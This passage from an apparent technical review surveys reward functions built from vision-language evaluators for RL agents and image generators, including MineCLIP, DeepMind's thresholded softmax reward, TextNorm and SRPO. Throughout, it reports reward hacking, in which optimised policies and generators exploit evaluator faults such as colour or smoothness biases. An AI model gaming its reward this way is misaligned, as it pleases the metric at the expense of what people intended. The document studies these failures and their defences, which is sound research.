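They fixed it by changing the evaluator and keeping the formula. Retraining MineCLIP on cleaner video and text raised success at hunting chickens from zero to 15.3%. They then made the score depend more on how large the target appears. During training, when the object named in a transcript was small in the clip, they sometimes replaced the clip with a wrong one. The smaller the object, the more often they did this, up to half the time. The resulting evaluator, CLIP4MC, raised success at hunting chickens to 26.1%. For hunting cows, success was 11.6% with the original MineCLIP, 17.3% with the retrained version and 39.8% with CLIP4MC. All three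 did about equally well on milking and shearing, which don't require a long chase.

### A yes-or-no reward from a list of tasks

In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), Baumli, Baveja and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents with rewards from CLIP models, which they did not train further on the environments. They used no true reward during training and checked the agents' real success only to evaluate them.

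Their program computes a softmax over the goal and a set of alternative goals, then applies a threshold β:

reward = 1 if the goal's share is greater than β, and 0 otherwise

An attempt ends when the agent earns the reward of 1 or runs out of time. The program draws the alternatives at random from the list of tasks known to be possible in the environment and keeps them fixed throughout training, so the same view always earns the same reward for a given goal. This avoids the noise that DISCERN's rewards had when its decoys changed between attempts.

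If the alternatives stay the same throughout training, so do any gaps in them. For example, if the alternatives drawn for "lift the red mug" included no other mug, lifting a blue mug might pass every time, and the agent would have all of training to discover this. Drawing from a list of similar tasks makes such gaps less likely. On a phone, for example, every alternative to one app is another app. Random alternatives worked much worse for image generators in the TextNorm experiments, where prompts varied far more.

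The agents worked in two environments. Playhouse is a simulated home that the agent sees in the first person. Its tasks were to find an object, lift one, or pick one up and place it next to another. AndroidEnv is an emulated phone that the agent operates by swiping, touching and typing. Its task was to open one of ten common apps, such as Gmail or the calculator, or one from a larger set with fifty less familiar apps.

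In each set of tasks, true success on held-out goals rose with the CLIP reward. The CLIP reward stayed above the true reward by a steady amount because the evaluator scored some failures as successes. Baumli and colleagues did not observe reward hacking within their training budget.

On a fixed set of Playhouse recordings, the trade-off between precision (the share of accepted attempts that were real successes) and recall (the share of real successes that were accepted) improved steadily as evaluators grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Agents trained on the more accurate evaluators also achieved more. The wording "Screenshot of [app] on Android" produced better agents than "Open [app]", probably because CLIP learned from captions, which describe what a picture shows and seldom give commands.

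The flattening of the softmax reduces what the agent gains by making the view look even more like the goal, and the threshold removes that gain entirely once the share passes β. However, a single misleading frame is enough to cause a false positive, which earns the full reward. Raising β makes false positives rarer but also misses more real successes.

Baumli and colleagues report no agent trained on plain CLIP similarity, so the absence of hacking cannot be attributed to the comparison with alternative descriptions. Theory suggests that such an agent would have done worse. CLIP's similarities usually lie within a narrow range, so a view that scored slightly higher under every description could pass a fixed threshold for every goal. The softmax cancels that advantage, but nobody measured how often such views occur in Playhouse or on the phone. Hacking may also have been absent because the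 training was too short, because the yes-or-no reward prevented it by itself, or because the environments offered few misleading views.

### Measuring from a neutral description

*Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) used a single alternative, a neutral description of the scene. For the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling", the alternative was "a humanoid robot". The paper calls this method goal-baseline regularisation.

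CLIP turns the goal, the neutral description and the current image into three embeddings, g, b and s, all scaled to length 1. A straight line through b and g represents the change from the neutral scene to the goal. The image's embedding usually lies well off this line, partly because of things unrelated to the goal, such as the colour of the floor. The method moves s towards the nearest point on the line and then measures how far it still is from g:

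reward = 1 − ½ × (distance between g and the moved point)²

A strength α sets how far the point moves. At α = 0 the point does not move, and the formula gives the plain cosine similarity between image and goal. At α = 1 it moves all the way onto the line, which removes its component perpendicular to the line.

The full-strength reward is closely related to the difference score. The image's place on the line depends only on

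(similarity of s to g) − (similarity of s to b)

The reward rises with this difference until the point reaches g, and would fall if it went past. For strengths in between, multiplying out the formula gives a weighted average:

reward = (1 − α)² × plain CLIP score + (1 − (1 − α)²) × full-strength reward

At α = 0.5, the plain score therefore has a weight of one quarter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the goal and neutral descriptions have a cosine similarity of 0.8. One image has a similarity of 0.30 to the goal description and 0.25 to the neutral one, and a glossier image has similarities of 0.35 and 0.30. Under plain CLIP, the glossier image leads by 0.05. At α = 0.5 the lead is only 0.0125, and at α = 1 both images score 0.97.

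Rocamonde and colleagues tuned α instead of using full strength, because the line might not capture everything that matters about the goal. They report that most intermediate values gave a better reward than either extreme.

They began with two classic control problems. One was CartPole, a pole-balancing task like the one used to test DISCERN. They removed the rule that ends an attempt when the pole falls, because under that rule any positive reward would teach the agent to keep the pole up, even one unrelated to the picture. The CLIP reward was highest with the pole upright at every regularisation strength, and regularisation changed little.

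In MountainCar, a car has to climb a hill to a flag. With the game's usual abstract graphics, the reward rose and fell erratically along the slope, and the agents failed to learn. After the researchers added realistic textures, regularisation made the reward follow the slope much more closely. Agents then reached 100% success at most regularisation strengths, as they did in CartPole, so it is hard to tell which strength was best.

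The main experiments used a simulated humanoid robot, with one sentence describing each of eight poses. After 10 million training steps, one of the researchers watched 100 attempts at each pose and counted an attempt as a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time.

| Pose | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling | 100% |
| Lotus position | 100% |
| Standing up | 100% |
| Arms raised | 100% |
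| Doing the splits | 100% |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |

All of these agents trained at α = 0, with plain CLIP similarity as the reward and no comparison. For each pose, the researchers evaluated the saved version with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs, where exploitation of the evaluator would be most likely to show. The robot still did what the sentence described for five of the eight poses. An absolute CLIP score can therefore still favour the intended behaviour after a fair amount of optimisation, which is another reason not to credit the comparison when a contrastive score does the same.

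Success depended heavily on the size of the CLIP model and the look of the scene. In the kneeling task, the success rate was 100% with the largest public CLIP model and zero with three smaller ones. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the rate was 36%. More realistic textures raised it to 91%, and a better camera angle brought it to 100%.

To study regularisation on the humanoid, Rocamonde and colleagues first measured how well the reward separated frames a person had labelled as kneeling from other frames. Regularisation improved the separation for all four sizes of CLIP and helped the smaller ones most. But the agent trained with the largest model already had a 100% success rate at kneeling without regularisation, so this task could not show whether better separation leads to better agents.

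They then trained agents with regularisation on the three poses that had gone badly, at strengths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Results were about the same as with plain CLIP at 0.2 and worse at the higher strengths. This is the only direct test of regularisation against plain CLIP on the humanoid, and it showed no benefit.

However, these poses were a poor test of resistance to hacking. The researchers suspect that CLIP could not distinguish crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing, and that the robot's rounded feet may make standing on one leg impossible. Neither problem comes from a preference that subtraction would remove. The neutral description, "a humanoid robot", was also a weak contrast for crossed arms, since it fits a robot that is just standing. "A humanoid robot standing with its arms at its sides" would have been a closer alternative, but it would help only if CLIP could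 distinguish the two poses.

### Later findings on similarity rewards

In later experiments, plain similarity was a less dependable reward than the humanoid results suggest. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested it in three game environments with long sequences of steps, including Montezuma's Revenge. Agents that received similarity rewards often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring. In Montezuma's Revenge, they tended to repeat the easiest action that earned reward, such as moving in a particular direction, and neglected harder actions that had to be well timed.

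Although trained on expert play, the evaluators gave high scores to recordings that plainly failed the instruction. Huang and colleagues reversed recordings, cut them short, reordered their parts and added "do not" to the instruction, and the scores stayed high. In a separate test with artificial errors, rewarding failures harmed learning more than failing to reward successes. They proposed a yes-or-no reward combined with a term based on mutual information, which they report improved learning considerably.

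One of their examples is "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill", which an evaluator can confuse because they share most of their words. If the evaluator couldn't distinguish them, a softmax over the two instructions would give each about half, whichever pill the agent took. Subtracting the chance level would leave a reward of about zero. The agent would get no unearned reward, but it also couldn't learn from this reward which pill to take.

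Researchers have also applied difference scores to simulated driving, where "drive safely" is hard to picture. *VLM-RL* (2024) takes a view's similarity to "the road is clear with no car accidents", subtracts its similarity to a description of two cars that have collided, and halves the result. It limits this score to between −0.03 and 0, then rescales it to between 0 and 1. A view therefore gets the maximum if it matches the clear-road description at least as well as the crash description. The rescaled score sets a target speed, and the reward also depends on sensor data about the car's speed, position in the lane and direction.

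*VLM-RL* includes a theorem that this reward leads the agent towards the desired behaviour and away from the undesired one. The theorem assumes that CLIP's embeddings accurately capture what the views and descriptions mean, so it doesn't cover the errors that an agent would exploit. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that the softmax reward from DeepMind works poorly on its own in continuous driving, because matching a description doesn't show that a manoeuvre is physically feasible. It also warns that goal-baseline regularisation, which has no description of what to avoid, may reward unsafe situations that partly match the target.

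CLIP remains in use partly because it is fast. *Reward-Zero* (2026) tested whether rewards detected progress in 18 short steps forward through a task. A reward computed directly from CLIP detected it in 13 steps, and the best methods that first had a larger model describe the image detected it in 12. The difference is negligible, but CLIP took about 5 milliseconds per frame and the larger model took about 2 seconds.

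Many robotics researchers now use models that can answer questions about a video. *VLAW* (2026) found that such a model answered "yes" too often when asked whether a robot had succeeded. The researchers counted an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives in 40 hand-labelled attempts. The threshold resembles DeepMind's, but the probabilities here are spread over answers to the same question rather than over alternative instructions, so the score is still absolute.

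## TextNorm: image rewards normalised over similar prompts

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open image generator, on four existing evaluators. With too much optimisation, its pictures became less faithful to their prompts and less realistic. Two of the evaluators, CLIP and BLIP-2, were trained on images and captions. The other two, ImageReward and PickScore, were also trained on large collections of human preferences, but this did not prevent the damage.

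TextNorm (textual normalisation) is a proposed remedy that replaces an evaluator's absolute score for an image with a softmax over the real prompt and a set of similar prompts.

### The softmax as confidence

Kim and colleagues treat the softmax as a measure of the evaluator's confidence. If an image scores barely higher under "a photo of two dogs" than under "a photo of three dogs", confidence is low, and the reward should be lower than the raw score suggests. The idea comes from work on image classifiers, where a low softmax probability is commonly treated as a sign that the answer may be wrong.

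Strictly, a share is a probability only if exactly one candidate can be right and the list contains every candidate. The second condition can't be met exactly, because there are infinitely many prompts with different meanings. Kim and colleagues argue that a few similar prompts are enough, because a prompt unlike the real one in both wording and meaning will rarely score highly and so adds almost nothing to the sum.

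TextNorm's alternatives do not always meet the first condition. For "an umbrella on top of a spoon", the alternatives include "a spoon" and "an umbrella". A correct picture fits both, so it loses part of its share to them. The share is therefore a poor probability, but it may still be a useful reward because a picture of a spoon alone loses much more.

### Writing the alternatives

For simple prompts, a rule produces the alternatives. If the prompt asks for four horses, the alternatives ask for other numbers of horses. For more complicated prompts, the researchers had GPT-4 write the alternatives, guided by examples in eight categories, such as counting, colours and spatial relations. They based many of the examples on mistakes that image generators often make. One alternative to "a blue bird and a brown bear" asks for a blue bear and a brown bear with no bird, which is what a generator produces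 when it mixes up the colours and the animals. For a sign that says "Diffusion", one alternative asks for a sign misspelled as "Difision".

In other examples, the alternative prompts differ more from the original. For "a heart made of chocolate", they range from a star made of caramel to a dinosaur made of chocolate eggs. All of them change the shape, so none describes a heart made of something else. An ordinary red heart would fit all of these alternatives badly, so it could still get a high normalised reward without any chocolate in it.

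### Combining two evaluators

PickScore agreed with people better than the other evaluators overall, but on some images ImageReward did better. Kim and colleagues therefore applied the softmax to each of them separately, which put both on the same scale from 0 to 1, and combined the two shares. For prompts that named two objects they used the plain average. For all other prompts they subtracted a penalty for disagreement:

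reward = average share − λ × variance of the shares

If the two shares are 0.9 and 0.5, for example, the average is 0.7 and the variance is 0.04, so with λ = 1 the reward is 0.66. Two shares of 0.7 would give a reward of 0.7. If an image exploits a fault in only one evaluator, both the lower average and the variance penalty therefore reduce its reward.

### A benchmark of 27,500 images

The researchers built a benchmark called TIA2 to measure how well the scores agree with human judgments. It has 550 prompts, each with 50 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. A "comprehensive" set has 100 prompts from existing collections. A counting set asks for one to six of each of 25 objects, such as "three deer", and a composition set asks for every possible pair of those objects. Three annotators judged whether each image matched its prompt, and by majority vote they accepted 42% of the images.

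The main measure of accuracy is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good image scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one for the same prompt. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC suits the purpose because training also compares images made for the same prompt.

| Evaluator | Comprehensive | Counting | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.683 | 0.565 | 0.613 |
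| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |
| TextNorm (both evaluators) | 0.788 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

TextNorm was the most accurate on all three sets, with the smallest gain on the comprehensive prompts. It also improved the ranking of the highest-scoring images, which are the ones optimisation favours. For counting prompts, average precision among the five highest-scoring images was 0.877 with TextNorm, compared with 0.711 with PickScore.

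The researchers tuned the temperature and the penalty on this same benchmark, so the results are not from unseen prompts. They describe the tuning as light, and adjusting two settings leaves little room for overfitting to 550 prompts. The benchmark provides almost no evidence about written words, because the annotators accepted only two of the 500 images for prompts that asked for specific text.

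Kim and colleagues also published the AUROC for each counting prompt. Averaging those figures over the objects gives a more uneven picture.

| Number requested | ImageReward | PickScore | TextNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Two | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Three | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Four | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Five | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Six | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The whole gain came from prompts for three or more objects. For a single object, TextNorm did worse than either evaluator alone. A picture of one car seldom has the wrong number of cars, so the annotators probably rejected such pictures for other faults, such as a badly deformed car. They were instructed to reject an image if its quality was poor enough to affect the match with the prompt. A deformed car lowers the scores for "one automobile" and "two automobiles" by about the same amount, so comparing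 the scores cancels the fault's effect. The averages for one object may also be unreliable, because they probably rest on few rejected images. For three of the objects, all the labels were identical, so the researchers had to leave the prompt out.

### Near and random alternatives

An ablation, which adds the parts of the method one at a time, gives the best evidence on what the comparison with similar prompts contributed. It started from PickScore alone and averaged the results over all the prompts. AUPRC, the second measure, depends more than the first on whether the highest-scoring images are good.

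| Reward | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore, absolute score | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| PickScore, softmax over random prompts | 0.641 | 0.540 |
| PickScore, softmax over near alternatives | 0.780 | 0.704 |
| Near alternatives and the ensemble | 0.822 | 0.752 |

Comparing against random prompts made the evaluator much worse than making no comparison. This can happen even if such prompts add almost nothing to the sum, which would put the reward close to 1 for every image, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and tiny differences can change that order.

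Suppose, with invented scores, that the prompt is "three deer". A correct image scores 6 and an image of four deer scores 5. Under a random alternative, "a laptop and a suitcase", the correct image scores 3, perhaps because of a box-like shape in its background, and the wrong image scores 1. At temperature 1, the original prompt's softmax share is 0.95 for the correct image and 0.98 for the wrong one. Both shares are high, but the wrong image now ranks first. Under the near alternative "four deer", the correct image might score 5 and the wrong one 6. The shares are then 0.73 and 0.27, so the correct image ranks first.

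A random alternative prompt can therefore replace one irrelevant influence on the score, the image's general appeal, with another, its accidental resemblance to the alternative. General appeal probably also helped PickScore somewhat on this benchmark, because the annotators rejected badly drawn images. Alternatives close to the original prompt cancel general appeal too, but they test the detail most likely to be wrong.

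The result need not hold everywhere. Random alternatives served well enough for DeepMind's agents, whose lists contained only similar tasks.

Similar prompts can also go into an evaluator's training data. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) edits a prompt and generates an image from each version with the same random seed. The two prompts differ only in the edited words, so an evaluator trained on such pairs has to detect the edit, and it may then depend less on a softmax later.

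### How much the comparison contributed

Most of the AUROC gain came from the ensemble, which added 0.042 to the 0.016 from the near alternatives. The AUPRC gain was split more evenly, with 0.035 from the near alternatives and 0.048 from the ensemble.

The ablation has no row for an ensemble of plain scores. Its last step added ImageReward after a softmax over the same near alternatives, so some of the 0.042 gain may also be due to comparison. The counting results suggest this, because on prompts that asked for six objects, ImageReward was at chance and PickScore was only slightly better, yet TextNorm reached 0.76. Averaging two plain scores that barely reflect the number of objects would be very unlikely to reach 0.76. The comparison therefore probably produced much of the gain for counts of four to six, even though the ensemble accounts for most of the gain over the whole benchmark.

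The gains were also largest where the evaluators were weakest, so a better evaluator might gain less. *CARINOX* (2025) describes evaluators that check an image by answering questions about it, and reports that one of them, VQAScore, correlates more closely with human judgement.

### Selecting images and training the generator

Kim and colleagues tested in three ways whether TextNorm with the ensemble withstands optimisation, because agreement with people on a fixed set of images doesn't show that it will.

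The mildest test was best-of-n selection on 90 prompts from the benchmark, with n set to 16, 64 and 256. The images that BLIP-2 selected got worse as n grew, as one would expect from reward hacking. At n = 256, human raters judged that TextNorm's choices matched the prompt better than BLIP-2's in 69% of cases and worse in 4%. Against ImageReward the figures were 45% and 11%, and against PickScore 30% and 15%. The rest were ties.

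On image quality, though, TextNorm did worse than PickScore, and the gap widened as selection became stronger. Its choices won 17% of comparisons and lost 19% at n = 64, and won 9% and lost 24% at n = 256.

The second test was supervised fine-tuning on 30 of the prompts. For each prompt, the researchers generated 100 images and kept the 10 with the highest reward. They then trained Stable Diffusion on those images, giving more weight to the ones with higher rewards. The third test was reinforcement learning with DDPO, an algorithm that treats each step in generating an image as a decision. The generator kept producing new images during training, which created more opportunity for it to exploit faults in the reward.

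In both kinds of training, the researchers also used each reward to decide when to stop. They chose the saved version with the most images that scored higher than the original model's under that reward, taking the earliest if there was a tie. A poor reward could therefore both train the generator badly and select the wrong version of it.

Three annotators then compared 60 sets of four images from each pair of models. After supervised fine-tuning, the TextNorm model was judged better at matching the prompt about twice as often as it was judged worse, whether compared with the original model or with the models trained on ImageReward and PickScore. Its image quality was comparable or slightly better. After reinforcement learning, its advantage in matching the prompt was larger, but its image quality was worse.

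These results are encouraging for TextNorm as a whole, but they do not isolate the effect of comparing prompts. The rival models trained on one evaluator's absolute score, whereas TextNorm used two evaluators, as well as a softmax and, for most types of prompt, a penalty for disagreement. An ensemble is itself a known defence against reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reviews research on language models and concludes that ensembles reduce the problem but do not eliminate it, because all the evaluators may make the same mistakes on unfamiliar outputs. *Policy Optimized Text-to-Image Pipeline Design* (2025), for example, uses an ensemble in image generation without comparing prompts, and gives a reward of zero when its evaluators disagree too much.

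Two more training runs would have helped separate the causes. One would have used the average of the plain ImageReward and PickScore scores, and the other would have used PickScore alone with the softmax.

### Why image quality fell

Kim and colleagues suspect that their benchmark caused the loss of quality. Its annotators judged mainly whether images matched their prompts, and the researchers used those judgements to tune TextNorm. Reinforcement learning, the stronger method, may then have optimised for the match so heavily that the images got worse in other ways.

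That may be part of the reason, but different labels would probably not have solved the problem. Tuning changed only the temperature and the size of the penalty. General quality cancels in the softmax at any temperature, and the penalty depends only on the resulting shares, so no choice of these two settings could have made the reward include general quality. PickScore's absolute score still includes it, which fits with TextNorm's growing loss to PickScore in best-of-n selection.

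Evaluators can also be biased against good pictures. According to *Enhancing Reward Models for High quality Image Generation Beyond Text Image Alignment* (2025), ImageReward and PickScore typically score a basic image that covers the prompt higher than a richer one with details the prompt didn't mention. Training on such evaluators may help an older generator that often misses parts of the prompt, but it can lead a newer one, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, to produce sparse and unattractive pictures. If the extra detail lowers the score equally under every similar prompt, TextNorm cancels that bias as well, but it still gives the generator no reason to add the detail.

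As a remedy, Kim and colleagues suggest separate rewards for quality and for matching the prompt, which has since become common. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) trains its generator with one evaluator for aesthetics and another for the match between text and image. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* uses three rewards, for preference, faithfulness and constraints. Before combining them, it subtracts each reward's average over the batch and divides by its standard deviation, so that the reward with the largest scale doesn't dominate. It also includes a veto against reward hacking.

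### A later test that changed only the reward

A 2026 experiment comes closer to the missing control, although it uses a different evaluator. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *CANDOR*, had an image generator score its own pictures. Generators of this type learn to remove noise from images. The method adds known noise to a finished picture and measures how accurately the generator can identify that noise, first with the prompt and then with an empty prompt. The reward is

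log(error with the empty prompt) − log(error with the real prompt)

This is a difference score with the empty prompt as the alternative. The reward is high when the prompt helps the generator predict the picture. An earlier method, SOLACE, used only the second error, and so rewarded any picture the generator could easily clean up.

Such pictures are often just simple. Among images for the same prompt, the absolute score had a correlation of about −0.75 with complexity, measured by compressed file size. It had a correlation of 0.999 with the score under the empty prompt, so nearly all of its variation came from the part that depends only on the image. It ranked correct images above incorrect ones about as often as chance would.

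Taking logarithms lets the comparison also cancel effects that multiply both errors, such as a picture's complexity. Suppose a plain picture has errors of 0.10 without the prompt and 0.08 with it, and a complicated one has errors four times as large, 0.40 and 0.32. Subtracting the errors directly would give differences of 0.02 and 0.08, so complexity would still affect the reward. The logarithms of the errors differ by 0.22 for both pictures, so the two get the same reward.

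Lee and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with each reward, keeping the rest of the training the same. They tested the resulting models on GenEval, which uses an object detector to check objects and their relations, and on prompts that asked for text in the image. Higher scores are better on both.

| Model | GenEval | Written text | Average file size on GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.687 | 0.626 | 334 KiB |
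| Absolute score | 0.474 | 0.446 | 213 KiB |
| Contrastive score | 0.706 | 0.704 | 374 KiB |

Training on the absolute score produced clear reward hacking, as the pictures became simpler and followed their prompts less well. The contrastive score prevented this and improved the generator a little on GenEval and substantially on written text. Only the reward changed, so the difference is due to the comparison, and no ensemble is involved. However, the result comes from one generator and one unusual evaluator, whose absolute score carried almost no information about the prompt to begin with. The collapse also isn't inevitable, since the public SOLACE model, which its developers had trained on an absolute score of this kind, stayed close to the original generator.

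Measured quality rose, whereas it had fallen with TextNorm. Aesthetic scores went from 5.38 to 5.45, and scores from PickScore, ImageReward and a third preference evaluator also increased. These automatic measures share some of the biases that training can exploit, but the generator had not trained on any of them. The reward doesn't measure general quality, so the improvement must be indirect, perhaps because a clearly drawn subject is easier to predict from its prompt.

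Lee and colleagues considered two explanations that would undermine their gains. Because the generator is its own evaluator, it could raise the reward by getting worse at predicting images without a prompt. But on a fixed set of images, its error with an empty prompt fell slightly after training. The training might also have only imitated stronger guidance, a standard setting that amplifies the prompt's effect during image generation. But the original model's score for written text never exceeded 0.644 at any guidance strength they tried, compared with 0.704 for the trained model.

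Lee and colleagues also replaced the empty prompt with a random one from the same benchmark. The reward then ranked 62% of GenEval pairs and 61% of written-text pairs correctly, compared with 60% and 63% with the empty prompt. Random alternatives did no harm here, unlike in the TextNorm ablation. One likely reason is that the absolute score was already at chance, so the comparison could not remove any useful signal, whereas PickScore started at 0.764. GenEval's prompts are also short and similar in form, so a random one is closer to the original prompt. They tested random prompts only for ranking existing images, so we don't know whether a generator trained against them would do as well.

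## SRPO: the same image scored under two opposed prompts

The image rewards described so far mostly test what a picture shows, but subtracting scores can also test how it looks. In September 2025, Shen, Li and colleagues at Tencent proposed Semantic Relative Preference Optimization (SRPO) in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*. SRPO scores each training image twice with the same evaluator, once with a wanted phrase in front of the prompt and once with an unwanted phrase, and uses the difference as the reward. For more realistic pictures, the phrases might be "Realistic photo" and "CG Render" (CG is short for computer graphics).

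### What the difference rewards

The evaluators in these experiments are built like CLIP, with a score proportional to the dot product f · C of the image's embedding f and the text's embedding C. Let C₁ be the embedding of the prompt with the wanted phrase and C₂ the embedding of the same prompt with the unwanted one. Then

reward = f · C₁ − f · C₂ = f · (C₁ − C₂)

The vector C₁ − C₂ points from the unwanted description to the wanted one. As in goal-baseline regularisation at full strength, only the image's position along that direction counts:

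reward = (length of C₁ − C₂) × (component of f along C₁ − C₂)

A change to the picture therefore earns reward only if it moves the embedding from "CG Render" towards "Realistic photo".

Shen and colleagues want to remove several known biases. HPSv2, an evaluator trained on human preferences, favours reddish images, PickScore favours purple ones and ImageReward favours overexposed areas. Such evaluators also tend to prefer smooth images. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports another bias, towards attractive faces, based on how the scores of seven evaluators changed when photographs of faces were edited. ImageReward was less affected.

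If a reddish tint raises both scores equally, the subtraction cancels its effect, as it does for any preference that depends only on the image. The subtraction can even reverse a bias. For example, smooth skin may raise an evaluator's score under both prompts, but raise it more under a computer graphics prompt than under a photograph prompt, so it lowers the reward.

The invented scores below show what the difference rewards when the prompt is "two dogs".

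| Image | With "Realistic photo" | With "CG Render" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of two dogs | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| The same photo with a reddish tint | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Glossy rendering of two dogs | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Photo of two cats | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The glossy rendering scores highest under both prompts but has the lowest difference between the two scores. But the photo of two cats gets the same reward as the photo of two dogs, because both prompts ask for dogs and that request also cancels out. The reward therefore trains the generator to make photographs but does little to train it to follow the rest of the prompt.

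Shen and colleagues also suggest a weighted version, which can be written as

reward = f · C₂ + k × (f · C₁ − f · C₂)

With k = 5, for instance, the difference counts five times and the plain score under the unwanted prompt counts once. The plain score keeps some reward for showing dogs, but it also brings back some of the reward for the reddish tint. No value of k keeps one and removes the other, because both come from the same term.

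### Why late denoising steps invite hacking

SRPO comes with a second technique, Direct-Align, which changes the stage of image generation where training happens. A generator such as FLUX removes noise in steps, and the early steps determine the layout while the later ones refine texture and colour.

The evaluator is a neural network, so a program can calculate how a small change in each of the generator's weights would alter the score and adjust the weights accordingly. This is much faster than learning by trial and error. Shen and colleagues saw visible changes in FLUX's images within 30 training steps, compared with more than 100 for group-relative methods. Training this way also leads the generator more directly to exploit the evaluator's faults.

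Earlier methods of this kind, such as ReFL and DRaFT, trained only the late denoising steps. Calculating the effect of an early step through all the later ones takes a lot of memory and tends to become unstable. Jumping straight from a very noisy image to a finished one avoids that calculation but produces a poor image that the evaluator can't score reliably. The layout is already settled by the late steps, but the generator can still change the tint or smooth the surfaces, and the evaluators overvalue those changes.

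Direct-Align gets a clear picture from an early step by using noise that the program already knows. It starts with a finished image x₀ and mixes in random noise ε:

noisy image = α × x₀ + σ × ε

Here α and σ set how much of the image and how much of the noise go into the mixture. Because the program chose ε, it could subtract all the noise and recover x₀ exactly. Instead, it lets the generator predict a small portion of the noise, Δσ, and removes the rest using the known values. Working through the algebra gives

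recovered image = x₀ + (Δσ ÷ α) × (ε − the generator's prediction of ε)

The recovered image differs from the original only by a scaled-down version of the generator's error. It is clear enough to score even when the noisy image is 95% noise, and its score still depends on the generator's weights. The method also makes the late steps count less in training.

Shen and colleagues tested whether timing matters by training FLUX with Direct-Align and PickScore on the noisiest quarter of the denoising process, the least noisy quarter, or all of it. For each of 200 prompts, annotators compared the three resulting images and marked the worst as hacked if it was too saturated, too smooth or short of detail. Hacking was much more frequent with training on only the least noisy quarter, and still considerable with training on the whole process.

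Direct-Align also allows SRPO to apply the two halves of its reward at different points, rewarding the wanted phrase when the generator removes noise and penalising the unwanted one when it adds noise back (inversion). The two scores then come from slightly different versions of the picture, so the evaluator's biases may not cancel exactly. In the notes to their code, Shen and colleagues recommend adjusting the weights of the two halves by hand, with one adjustment to protect the layout and another to correct oversaturated colours.

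### The experiment on FLUX.1-dev

FLUX.1-dev is an open image generator with 12 billion parameters. Shen and colleagues trained it with several methods, all using the evaluator HPSv2.1. ReFL, DRaFT, DanceGRPO (a group-relative method) and Direct-Align alone used the absolute score. SRPO used Direct-Align with the difference score.

Trained annotators then rated images for 500 prompts, with five annotators per prompt. They rated realism, aesthetic quality and other criteria as "excellent", "good", "pass" or "fail". The human ratings below are the percentages of images rated excellent.

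| Method | Realism | Aesthetic quality | Overall | HPS score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev before training | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 | 0.289 | 0.678 |
| ReFL | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 | 0.298 | 0.656 |
| DRaFT | 8.3 | 9.7 | 4.7 | 0.296 | 0.636 |
| DanceGRPO | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.7 | 0.297 | 0.585 |
| Direct-Align alone | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 | 0.294 | 0.668 |
| SRPO | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 | 0.289 | 0.665 |

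Every method that trained on the absolute score raised it, but none improved the human ratings by more than a tenth of a point. ReFL, DanceGRPO and Direct-Align made realism clearly worse, which is reward hacking. SRPO left the absolute score unchanged, but the share of images rated excellent for realism rose almost fivefold.

The researchers also measured the difference between the HPS scores for "Realistic photo" and "CG Render". It rose from 0.463 to 0.505 with SRPO, but fell to 0.448 with Direct-Align alone and to 0.414 with DanceGRPO. The drops show that HPSv2.1 could detect the images moving away from photographs while its absolute score was rising, but the absolute score gave that information too little weight.

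SRPO did not improve prompt-following, and the GenEval score fell slightly, from 0.678 to 0.665. This is expected, because the part shared by the two prompts cancels out of the reward. DanceGRPO lost far more, even though its reward included the match with the prompt. SRPO's short training may have limited the loss by giving the generator little time to drift.

### How much of the gain comes from the comparison

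Direct-Align alone is a close control for SRPO because it uses the same generator, evaluator and basic training technique, and differs mainly in the reward. The gap between 5.9% and 38.9% is also far too large to be explained by chance differences between annotators.

But SRPO changed the reward in two ways at once, by adding words about style to the prompt and by subtracting one score from another. The annotators rated realism and were told to mark images down for oily surfaces, oversaturated colours, unnatural highlights and overly simple textures. SRPO's added words described roughly what they were looking for, whereas the plain HPS reward included no request for realism. A run that rewarded the score under "Realistic photo" without subtracting anything would have separated the two changes. Shen and colleagues describe such a reward and say that it keeps the evaluator's biases, but their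 main comparison doesn't include it.

Their code notes come close to supplying the missing result. They advise anyone adapting the method to turn off the inversion branch, which carries the penalty, and check whether reward hacking appears. If it does, the code is probably working. Evidently they saw hacking without the penalty regularly enough to use it as a test, but they give no measurements.

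There are two other reasons to be cautious about the size of the gain. SRPO trained for 5.3 GPU-hours and Direct-Align alone for 16, so the control had more opportunity to exploit the evaluator. The annotators also marked images down for faults relative to the other images they saw, so one method with a very different look could lower the ratings of all the others. This makes 8.2% and 38.9% hard to interpret as absolute measures of quality.

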